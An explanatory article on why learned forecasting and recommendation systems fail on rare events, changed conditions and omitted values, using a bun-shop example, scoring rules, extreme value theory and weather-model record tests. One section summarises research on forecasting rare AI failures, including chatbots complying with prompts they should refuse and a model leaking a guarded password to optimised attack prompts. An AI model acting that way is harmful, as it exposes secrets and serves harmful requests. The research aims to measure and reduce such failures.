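# Why learned forecasting and recommendation systems fail on rare events, changed conditions and values left out of their objective

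## What forecasting and recommendation systems learn, and what they take for granted

A forecasting system estimates something nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next month's sales or the chance that a borrower will default. A recommendation system, or recommender, picks a few items from a very large stock to show to a particular person. Recommenders select much of what people see on social media, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022).

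Recommendation systems also make forecasts, because they rank items by predicting how a person will respond to each. Both kinds of system learn from past records, and their predictions guide decisions such as how much stock a shop orders or which post a feed shows first. This approach has three weaknesses. The records may contain too few examples of an event, or none. Conditions may have changed since the records were collected. The decision may also depend on something the system's objective leaves out.

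### Training by average loss

Consider a small food shop that bakes buns every morning and wants to forecast how many it will sell. Its records pair inputs, written x (the day of the week, the season, the weather), with outcomes, written y (buns sold). The range and frequency of cases in those records make up the training distribution. A model is a rule f that turns x into a prediction, with adjustable numbers inside it, and training means adjusting those numbers. Engineers first choose a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. A computer then searches for the model whose loss, averaged over all n past pairs, is smallest:

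$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, illustrates the idea with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Counting the males and females at each number of rings and always guessing the more common sex means guessing male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. This rule is still often wrong because the two sexes have similar shells, but no other rule based only on the rings makes fewer mistakes.

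What a model learns depends on the loss. For quantities such as sales the usual choice is squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the shop sells 10 buns nine times out of ten, and 110 the tenth time, when a coach party stops outside unannounced. For any single guess c, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(E[Y \mid x]-c\big)^2$$

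The variance does not depend on the guess c, and the other part is zero when c equals the average outcome. So a model that minimises squared error learns the conditional mean, which is the average of the outcomes that could follow from the available information. Here that is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20, although the shop has never sold 20 buns on any such day. With absolute error as the loss, the best guess would be the median, which is 10, and the coach parties would have no effect on the forecast.

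Engineers test a trained model on records held back from training. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that this test assumes the training and test cases come from one fixed process, so that success means doing "more of the same". A low test loss is therefore good evidence about days like the recorded ones, but weak evidence about a day unlike any of them, or about next year if the process changes. The textbook warns that even small natural variations in the process can make predictions much worse.

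### Forecasts that state probabilities

Twenty, the conditional mean, is also a bad number of buns to bake. Demand is 10 buns with 90% probability and 110 with 10% probability. If a bun sells for $3, costs $1.20 to make, and is worthless the next day, baking 10 earns $18 a day on average and baking 20 earns $9. If a bun costs only 20 cents to make, the best plan is to bake 110, which earns $38 a day on average, compared with $29 for baking 20. To choose how many to bake, the shop needs the probability of each level of demand, not just the mean.

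Training a model to state probabilities requires a way of marking them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the standard tool. A scoring rule S(P, y) gives a penalty to a forecast P once the outcome y is known. The score is proper if a forecaster who believes the true distribution is Q expects the smallest penalty by reporting Q:

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P$$

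where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. The score is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score, (p − y)², has this property. Let the true chance of selling out be 30%. A forecaster who reports 0.3 pays on average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while a report of 0.1 or 0.5 costs 0.25. Absolute error, |p − y|, lacks the property: a report of 0.3 costs 0.42 on average and a report of zero only 0.30, so it pays the forecaster to call the event impossible.

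For quantities, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for "at most 1 bun", "at most 2 buns" and so on along the whole scale. In the bun example, the honest forecast has an average penalty of 9, compared with 10 for a forecast of exactly 10 buns and 18 for a forecast of exactly 20. Training works as before, with the score in place of the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel write that strictly proper scores play the same role for the whole conditional distribution that squared error plays for the conditional mean.

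A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, and this matters most for rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one who always says 3%, by 0.0003 per forecast. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs.

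Researchers often check a forecast's calibration, which is the agreement between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 30% chance of selling out on each of 100 days, the shop should sell out on about 30 of them. A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. If the shop sells out on 30% of all days, a model that forecasts 30% every morning is calibrated and has a Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.21. A model that forecasts 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest is also calibrated if the shop sells out at those rates, but its score is 0.09.

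Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's stated prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain the day's sales on about 90 days in 100, and if it contains them on only 70, it is too narrow. But coverage is also an average, so in the example above an interval from 10 buns to 10 buns has exactly 90% coverage even though it misses every coach party.

### How a recommender ranks

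Large platforms mostly keep their code private, but company posts, engineers' papers and leaked documents point to a common design, which *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes. Moderation filters first remove forbidden items. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining items, possibly millions, to hundreds of candidates. A slower, more accurate model predicts how likely the user is to click, comment on or share each candidate. A formula combines these predictions into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. A final pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep ten posts on the same story from filling the screen.

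X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its code than its rivals. In the 2025 version the system gathers about 1,700 posts for each request, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Some come from accounts the user follows, others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has liked before. The description that X (2026) published with a later version lists fifteen predicted actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, tapping "not interested", and blocking or reporting the author. The score is a weighted sum:

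$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k)$$

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them sinks.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the distinction that matters most here. Predicting the actions is a forecasting task, and data can show whether the predictions are good. Setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each action is worth. In the code X released in 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Two invented posts show how much hangs on that one number, with the other two weights held at their old values:

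| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a reply | 2% | 0.5% |
| Predicted chance of a repost | 3% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 40% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The new weight puts post B ahead of post A, although the predictions haven't changed. X continues to adjust its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick interprets the code as showing that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December.

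Platforms rarely rank items by engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time) alone. Thorburn and colleagues note that they also add terms that push down items such as low-quality news. It is often hard for outsiders to establish how these terms work in practice. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 release where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published, and the parts that rank and filter posts were among the least open to inspection.

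The models that make the predictions are getting stronger. X now ranks posts with a network derived from its language model Grok, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is merging language models into its own recommenders. A stronger model can make the probabilities more accurate, but people still choose how much weight each one gets.

### The decision formula and the three failures

Baking buns and ranking posts are the same problem on paper. Write a for an action, x for what the system knows, y for the outcome, and u(a, y) for how good the outcome is if the system takes that action. The best action is the one with the highest expected value:

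$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, u(a, y)$$

For the shop, a is the number of buns to bake, y is the number customers want, and u is the day's profit. For the feed, a is showing a particular post, y records which actions the user takes, and u adds up the weights of those actions. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected value of u is X's weighted score. The action appears inside P because it can change the outcome. For example, users can't like a post they never saw. A published forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction.

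A system computes this with learned probabilities, P̂. Let P₀ stand for the process that produced the training records and P₁ for the process at work when the decision falls. The error in the probabilities is then the sum of two gaps:

$$P_1 - \hat P = (P_0 - \hat P) + (P_1 - P_0)$$

Rare and new events create a gap between P₀ and P̂ because the model has few or no cases to learn from. A lasting change in conditions creates a gap between P₁ and P₀, even if the model learned the old process perfectly. When both gaps are zero, the decision can still be bad if u leaves out something that matters (an omitted value). Stray and colleagues observe that the metrics a system optimises define its objectives, and that specifying those objectives well is known to be difficult.

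More records of the same kind bring P̂ closer to P₀, but slowly for rare events. They don't narrow the gap between P₀ and P₁, and they can make the model depend more on the old relationship. They also can't correct u, because they omit the same quantities as the old records.

The food shop can run into all three failures in a single year. In January a flood closes the supermarket across town and half the neighbourhood comes in for bread, but the shop's forecast is based on records that contain no flood. In spring the largest office nearby sends its staff to work from home for good, and the model keeps predicting the old lunch trade because it learned from years when the offices were full. All year the shop's app recommends whatever each customer is most likely to buy. One customer wants to eat less sugar but rarely resists cake. The app correctly predicts that she will buy the cake and puts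 it at the top of her screen, because its objective counts the sale and has no term for her wish to eat less sugar.

Real shops have experienced at least the change in conditions. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported during the COVID-19 pandemic that abrupt shifts in what people bought had disrupted online retail algorithms and inventory management models. The pandemic was a rare event when it arrived and a change in conditions while it lasted, so one episode can belong under both headings. CSET judged that machine learning works best when there is a continuous supply of fresh data and no single decision carries high stakes. The bun forecast meets both conditions on an ordinary morning but neither on the morning of the flood. On an ordinary morning, a wrong forecast affects only a tray of buns, and the day's sales help correct the model by the next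 morning.

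## Why rare events are hard to learn from data

### Events missing from the record

Suppose that the flood which closed the supermarket has a chance of 1 in 200 each year, and that the town's records go back 40 years. If the years are independent, the probability that the records contain no such flood is

$$0.995^{40} \approx 0.82$$

Among towns with a 0.5% chance of flooding each year, about four out of five will have no flood in 40 years of records, so a model trained on those records has no examples to learn from. The other towns' records overstate the risk, because even one flood in 40 years is a frequency of 2.5%, five times the true chance.

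An empty record still sets an upper limit on the risk. Statisticians look for the largest yearly chance p at which n years without the event would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, and the result is known as the rule of three. For 40 years the bound is about 7.5%, so the town's record is compatible with any flood risk from zero to one flood every 14 years or so. It would take about 600 years without a flood to lower the bound to 1 in 200.

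Pooling records from similar towns helps. Fifty towns together have 2,000 years of records, with ten floods expected. But the towns must share the same risk, and a storm that floods twenty of them at once provides little more information than one flood. Even ten independent floods leave the estimated frequency uncertain by about 30%, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. Cutting the uncertainty to 10% takes a hundred floods, or 20,000 years of records.

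Even a large sample can miss an event that is rare enough. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in everyday use would include about a hundred.

Most research on rare events covers cases where the data contain some examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) calls an event extremely rare if it makes up less than 1% of a dataset, and very rare if it makes up between 1% and 5%.

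### Small weight in the average loss

One dataset in *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) follows 5,636 people with prediabetes, of whom 3.2% died of cardiovascular disease. A model that gives everyone a zero risk of such a death is right 96.8% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.032, only slightly worse than the 0.031 for a model that gives everyone a more sensible risk of 3.2%. Both models assign every patient the same risk, so neither can distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

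The same thing happens with quantities. Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, rewrite the mean squared error as an average over outcomes:

$$\text{MSE} = \int p(y)\; E\big[e^2 \mid y\big]\, dy$$

Here e is the forecast error and p(y) is how common the outcome y is. Where p(y) is tiny, even a large error adds little to the average. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 1 on ordinary days and misses by 10 units on one day in a thousand. Each of those misses has a squared error of 100, so together they add 100/1000 = 0.1 to the average. Cutting the mean squared error on ordinary days by a tenth would lower the average about as much as forecasting every extreme day perfectly, and there are 999 times as many ordinary days to learn from.

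With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the low weight of rare cases would do no lasting harm, because the true conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error, rare cases included. But when data or model size is limited, the fit improves first where cases are common. In *xTime*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) say this imbalance is why time-series models tend to underpredict extreme events, and more so the rarer the event. Even a perfect model would still underpredict them to some extent, for a different reason.

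### Why even an ideal forecast falls short of extreme outcomes

Split the outcome into a part that the available information predicts and a part that it doesn't:

$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon$$

Measure Y from its average, in standard deviations, so that its variance is 1. Let σ² be the unpredictable share of the variance, belonging to ε, which is independent of μ. The ideal forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, μ. Now pick out the cases in which the outcome turned out to be y, and average the forecasts that preceded them. If both parts follow normal distributions, the answer is the regression of μ on Y:

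$$E[\mu \mid Y=y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mu,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,y = (1-\sigma^2)\,y$$

When 75% of the variance was predictable, outcomes 4 standard deviations above the mean had an average forecast of 3. The average forecast was 1.5 for outcomes of 2 and 4.5 for outcomes of 6, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. Forecasts fall short because an outcome of 4 usually requires both a high predictable part (μ) and a large positive unpredictable part (ε), and no forecast can include ε.

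The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal mean forecast is too low on average in any group of cases chosen because the outcome exceeded a threshold. If the forecast information stays the same, raising the threshold never narrows the gap.

The same forecasts have no bias when they are sorted by forecast instead of by outcome. When the forecast is 3, outcomes average 3. The full probability forecast also gives clear warning of extreme outcomes. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of exceeding 4 is 2.3%, about 700 times the long-run rate of 0.003%.

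Judging forecasters only on disasters favours those who exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

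One way out is to keep every case in the evaluation and restrict the score to the part of the scale that matters. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score does this by adding up Brier scores only above a level u fixed in advance:

$$\int_u^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z. Take the food shop again, which sells 10 buns nine times in ten and 110 when a coach party stops, and set u at 50:

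| Forecast | Average score, all days | Score on coach-party days only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 10 buns, 10% chance of 110 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 10 buns for certain | 6.0 | 60 |
| 110 buns for certain | 54 | 0 |

Lower scores are better. The honest forecast scores better than the permanent alarm over all days, but worse if the shop looks only at days when a coach came. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious counterpart for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides one, again by scoring competing forecasts over the same full set of events.

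The selection effect makes it harder to establish what learned models can't do. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on data underpredict values beyond their training maximum, and that the shortfall grows linearly with the distance beyond it. They sketch a proof and test the claim on four spells of extreme heat or cold, at places where the temperature turned out to be extreme. One model, Aurora, fell short by a further 0.28 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation in the observed extreme. An ideal mean forecast would produce the same slope if 28% of the variance were unpredictable, so this measurement alone can't show that Aurora failed to extrapolate. Showing that requires examining how each kind of model behaves outside its training data.

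### Prediction outside the training data

A regression tree sorts cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then predicts each group's average training outcome. Because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, if the shop has never sold more than 110 buns, a tree will never forecast more than 110, however high the water rises. A random forest averages many trees and has the same ceiling. Boosted trees, which add up many small corrections, can forecast a little above the largest training value, but once an input passes the last threshold the trees test, raising it further doesn't change their forecast either.

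What a neural network predicts beyond its training data depends on its design. Networks built from the common rectified linear units, which output zero or a straight line, continue in a straight line far from the data. The slope of that line is set where the training cases run out, and it may be wrong. Networks built from S-shaped units flatten out. Many flood models use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries forward a summary of past weather as numbers between −1 and 1. Its forecast is usually a weighted sum of those numbers, so it can't exceed a fixed maximum, however much rain falls.

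*HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical consistency for water models, tested an LSTM flood model on storms up to ten times the largest on record. The model turned only 35 mm (7%) of 526 mm of added rain into runoff, although the soil of the simulated catchment could hold no more than 320 mm. It failed every test with inputs outside its training range.

Equation-based models have an advantage on record-breaking events. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, the equations of atmospheric motion still apply beyond the historical record. Water is also conserved, however large the storm. But working models contain parts that engineers tune to past data, and those parts can fail on such events. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) reports that both equation-based and data-driven models may perform poorly in extreme floods and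 severe droughts. It cites the response of plants' leaf pores to drought as a process that equation-based models often get wrong.

Combining learned and physical models doesn't remove the problem either. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes an experiment by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, who withheld from training every year with a flow above the level expected once in five years. Purely learned models and hybrids with physical components both underestimated the largest flows. Some of the shortfall may be because these flows were selected for being large, but an LSTM's 7% runoff is far too low to be explained that way.

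### Reweighting and resampling

If rare cases carry too little weight, an obvious remedy is to give them more. Rudy and Sapsis divide each squared error by the frequency of its outcome:

$$L_{OW} = E\left[\frac{e^2}{p(y)}\right] = \int E\big[e^2 \mid y\big]\, dy$$

Dividing each error by how often its outcome occurs makes every level of outcome count equally. In simulations of turbulent fluids, loss functions of this kind made predictions of extreme events much more accurate, but this weighting alone often leads the model to over-predict them. In the bun shop example, the inputs don't distinguish days with 10 buns from days with 110, so weighting the two equally raises the best single forecast from 20 to 60. Rudy and Sapsis therefore add a second term, which grows when the model predicts a rare value and a common one occurs.

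Giving extreme outcomes extra weight in training helps when the inputs can predict them but the model hasn't learned the pattern. When the extremes are due to chance, the extra weight only shifts the forecast upwards. It is safer to weight by the inputs, for example by counting all winter days double, because this doesn't change the correct forecast for each input.

Li and colleagues train separate models for different levels of rarity instead of one model that compromises between them. Each model learns partly from the predictions of the model for values one level less rare, and another network combines their outputs. They report that this improves accuracy on extreme events by 3% to 78%. However, their stated aim is a small error on values that turned out to be rare, and the extremist forecaster also achieves that.

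Engineers usually handle rare yes-or-no events by changing the training data. Undersampling throws away common cases, and oversampling duplicates rare ones. SMOTE, the most popular method, creates new rare cases by placing points at random on the line between a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours. Engineers often continue until there are as many rare cases as common ones.

Balancing the classes changes the probabilities by a known amount. If the true event rate is π and the training set is half events, an ideal model's odds come out too high by a constant factor:

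$$\text{odds}_{\text{balanced}} = \text{odds}_{\text{true}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

In the prediabetes data the factor is about 30, so a patient with a true risk of 3.2% gets a prediction of 50%, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets 77%. Raising the alarm at 50% after balancing the data is therefore the same as raising it at 3.2% without balancing. That threshold makes sense if a missed death is about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that thinks so can lower its threshold to 3.2% instead of balancing the data.

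Experiments mostly support this. Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They measured ROC-AUC, which is how often a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who doesn't. None of three balancing methods improved it, and Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark, compares SMOTE with no resampling across 636 pairs of dataset and learning method. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairs on a measure that depends on the alarm threshold, but in only 49.7% on ROC-AUC, and it worsened the Brier score in 470 pairs. With random forests and boosted trees, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE even on the threshold-based measure.

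The survey also describes contrary evidence from a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, in which oversampling raised the average ROC-AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles or tuned thresholds. Resampling probably helps weak learning methods find the rare class and adds little to methods that already find it.

Researchers disagree about how seriously resampling damages calibration and whether engineers can undo the damage. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested five datasets and measured the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. SMOTE raised the gap only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the loss of data, because another balanced sample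 of about 50 cases did just as badly. But that sample had the same artificial event rate of 50%, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the event rate.

Liu found that dividing the odds by the known factor corrects for undersampling but not for SMOTE, whose invented cases also change what the rare class looks like. Refitting the probabilities on held-back real data cut SMOTE's gap to 0.021. However, Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which such refitting did not fully correct the predicted risks. A system that acts on probabilities can avoid the problem by being trained on the original data and having its threshold chosen afterwards.

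### Simulated extremes

SMOTE only creates cases that lie between recorded ones, so it can't produce an event worse than any on record, but a simulator built on physical or engineering knowledge can. Shyalika and colleagues describe simulated data as useful for events that have not happened yet, though they found much less research on it than on natural records. A water company could run a hydraulic model with storms twice the size of the largest on record and train a fast model on the results.

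The learned model then reproduces the simulator's mistakes, and there are no observations to check for them. The simulated storms also have to be weighted correctly. If extreme storms make up 10% of the training set but 0.1% of real cases, the model's probabilities will be as distorted as they are after oversampling. The standard correction weights each case by its true frequency divided by its frequency in the training set. For an event nobody has seen, the true frequency can't be counted from observations and has to be estimated another way.

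Generative models also build in assumptions about extremes. Diffusion models, which make samples by gradually removing noise, usually start from normally distributed noise, which has few extreme values. Garg and colleagues cite Pandey and colleagues (2024), who used noise with heavier tails and covered extreme values in United States weather data better, though their method adds one setting to choose.

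### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often events larger than any on record should occur. It uses the fact that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u follow nearly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y-u > z \mid Y>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is negative, outcomes have a maximum. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−z/β), so each further metre cuts the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier and very large events are much more likely.

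If outcomes exceed u on average λ times a year, the level that they exceed once in m years, called the return level, follows by setting λ times the probability above equal to 1/m:

$$x_m = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[(\lambda m)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Suppose that a river rose above 3 metres on 80 separate occasions in 40 years, so λ = 2, and that the fitted values are β = 0.5 metres and ξ = 0.1. For the 200-year level, λm = 400 and 400^0.1 = 1.82, which gives 3 + 5 × 0.82 = 7.1 metres. The record is a fifth as long as the period in question, and the answer depends heavily on ξ:

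| Shape ξ | 40-year level | 200-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.8 m | 5.3 m | 5.7 m |
| 0 | 5.2 m | 6.0 m | 6.8 m |
| 0.1 | 5.7 m | 7.1 m | 8.7 m |
| 0.3 | 7.5 m | 11.4 m | 17.6 m |

With 80 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.12, so we can hardly rule out any row of the table from the data. The table holds β fixed, and refitting β for each ξ would narrow the spread somewhat. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer excesses to fit.

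The method also assumes that the excesses are independent, that the process stays the same, and that the largest events have the same causes as the moderate ones. Engineers can make the excesses independent by counting each storm once. A new dam or a warming climate changes the process. The assumption about causes fails if spring snowmelt caused all 80 recorded floods but the 200-year flood will come from a hurricane. The record then contains no information about hurricane floods, even though the method can fit it very well.

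### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

Schwarzer and Niekum study the same problem in AI systems. They start from a method by Jones and colleagues (2025), which gives every test input a continuous score for how close the system comes to failing, for instance a transformed probability of a harmful reply. The score is informative even if no test input causes a failure. The method takes the highest scores, typically the top ten, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of S(τ), the share of inputs that score above τ:

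$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

Extending the line gives the score that one input in n will exceed. If the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity and one test input in a thousand exceeds 2, then one in a billion should exceed 5. The method forecasts how close the worst case comes to failure. A straight line corresponds to the ξ = 0 case of the generalised Pareto distribution.

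The forecast fails when the tail bends away from the line, or when the test lacks a kind of input that appears in use. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using a score that measured how likely a reply was to open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one of their constructed experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts nearly always has at least one.

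They address this by changing the AI model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards. In a navigation task, the method did no better than ordinary training until they also corrected the forecasts for both. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

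A model can become more predictable and less safe at the same time. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed a rule that stopped training from raising any risk score, and kept a single fixed split, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their training method also needs a sample as large as the deployment it imitates, and they tested it only on new tasks of the kinds used in training. They write that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on a rare kind, no forecaster that observes only common inputs can predict the scores on the rare kind.

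## Weather records as a test of forecasting the unprecedented

Weather is a good test of whether learned models can forecast events more extreme than any in their training data. Any one place rarely has its hottest July day on record, but across a global grid such records are broken many thousands of times a year. Researchers can also compare learned models with physics-based ones, which use the equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its present state.

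Learned weather models train mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physical model. On average, they now often score better than physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that GraphCast, a learned model from Google, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, HRES, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Extreme events count for little in such averages, and researchers disagree about whether learned models still do better in record-breaking weather.

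### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they deleted every moment at which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They also trained a control version on data that had the same amount removed at random but still included strong cyclones.

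The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, each with a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5. Sun and colleagues trained every version of the model five times and started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all 255 forecasts from the version trained on full data predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any this version was trained on, it typically weakened the storm towards the range in its training data.

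The control version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the cause. Choosing test storms for their strength makes most forecasts look too weak, but it affects every version equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. The version without strong cyclones forecast global weather and the storms' paths as well as the others did, so the usual scores didn't show the problem.

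The experiment may still exaggerate the problem because, for technical reasons, Sun and colleagues also had to delete the 12 hours before each deleted moment. The tropical storms that remained near 988 hPa were therefore ones that didn't strengthen past it, and a model trained on them could learn that storms stop growing at this level. In a natural record, the strongest storms are missing by chance, and the hours when storms approach that strength haven't been deleted.

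Two more versions were trained without the strong cyclones of one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both forecast that every test storm in the missing basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full model. Strong storms outside the tropics, with pressures just as low, remained in all the training sets but didn't help. They grow from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. FourCastNet could generalize from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

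Physical inconsistency doesn't explain the failure, because even the version with full data broke the normal balance between wind and pressure within about 200 km of a storm's centre, and it still forecast the storms' strength fairly well.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real weather records. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many records because neighbouring cells and successive days count separately.

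The test compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

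The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts of heat records were too cool. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors hardly grew for cold, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind only mildly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which physical equations don't have. They expected models that forecast probabilities to "likely face similar extrapolation challenges", and they recommended running physical and learned models side by side.

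Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which GraphCast predicted well. They cite a study by Sun, Hassanzadeh, Shaw and Pahlavan, which suggests that such forecasts are possible when similar extremes have occurred in other regions. The Dubai forecast is consistent with the FourCastNet result for ocean basins, but it covers only one event.

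Two replies published in October 2026 point to the forecaster's dilemma, the bias described in the previous section that comes from judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes. Because of this bias, the growing shortfall doesn't prove that the models have a cap. But HRES was less affected on the same events, and this difference needs an explanation.

### A mean forecast against a single simulation

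*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and similar models produce forecasts close to the conditional mean, while HRES is a single run of a physical model and shows one possible future.

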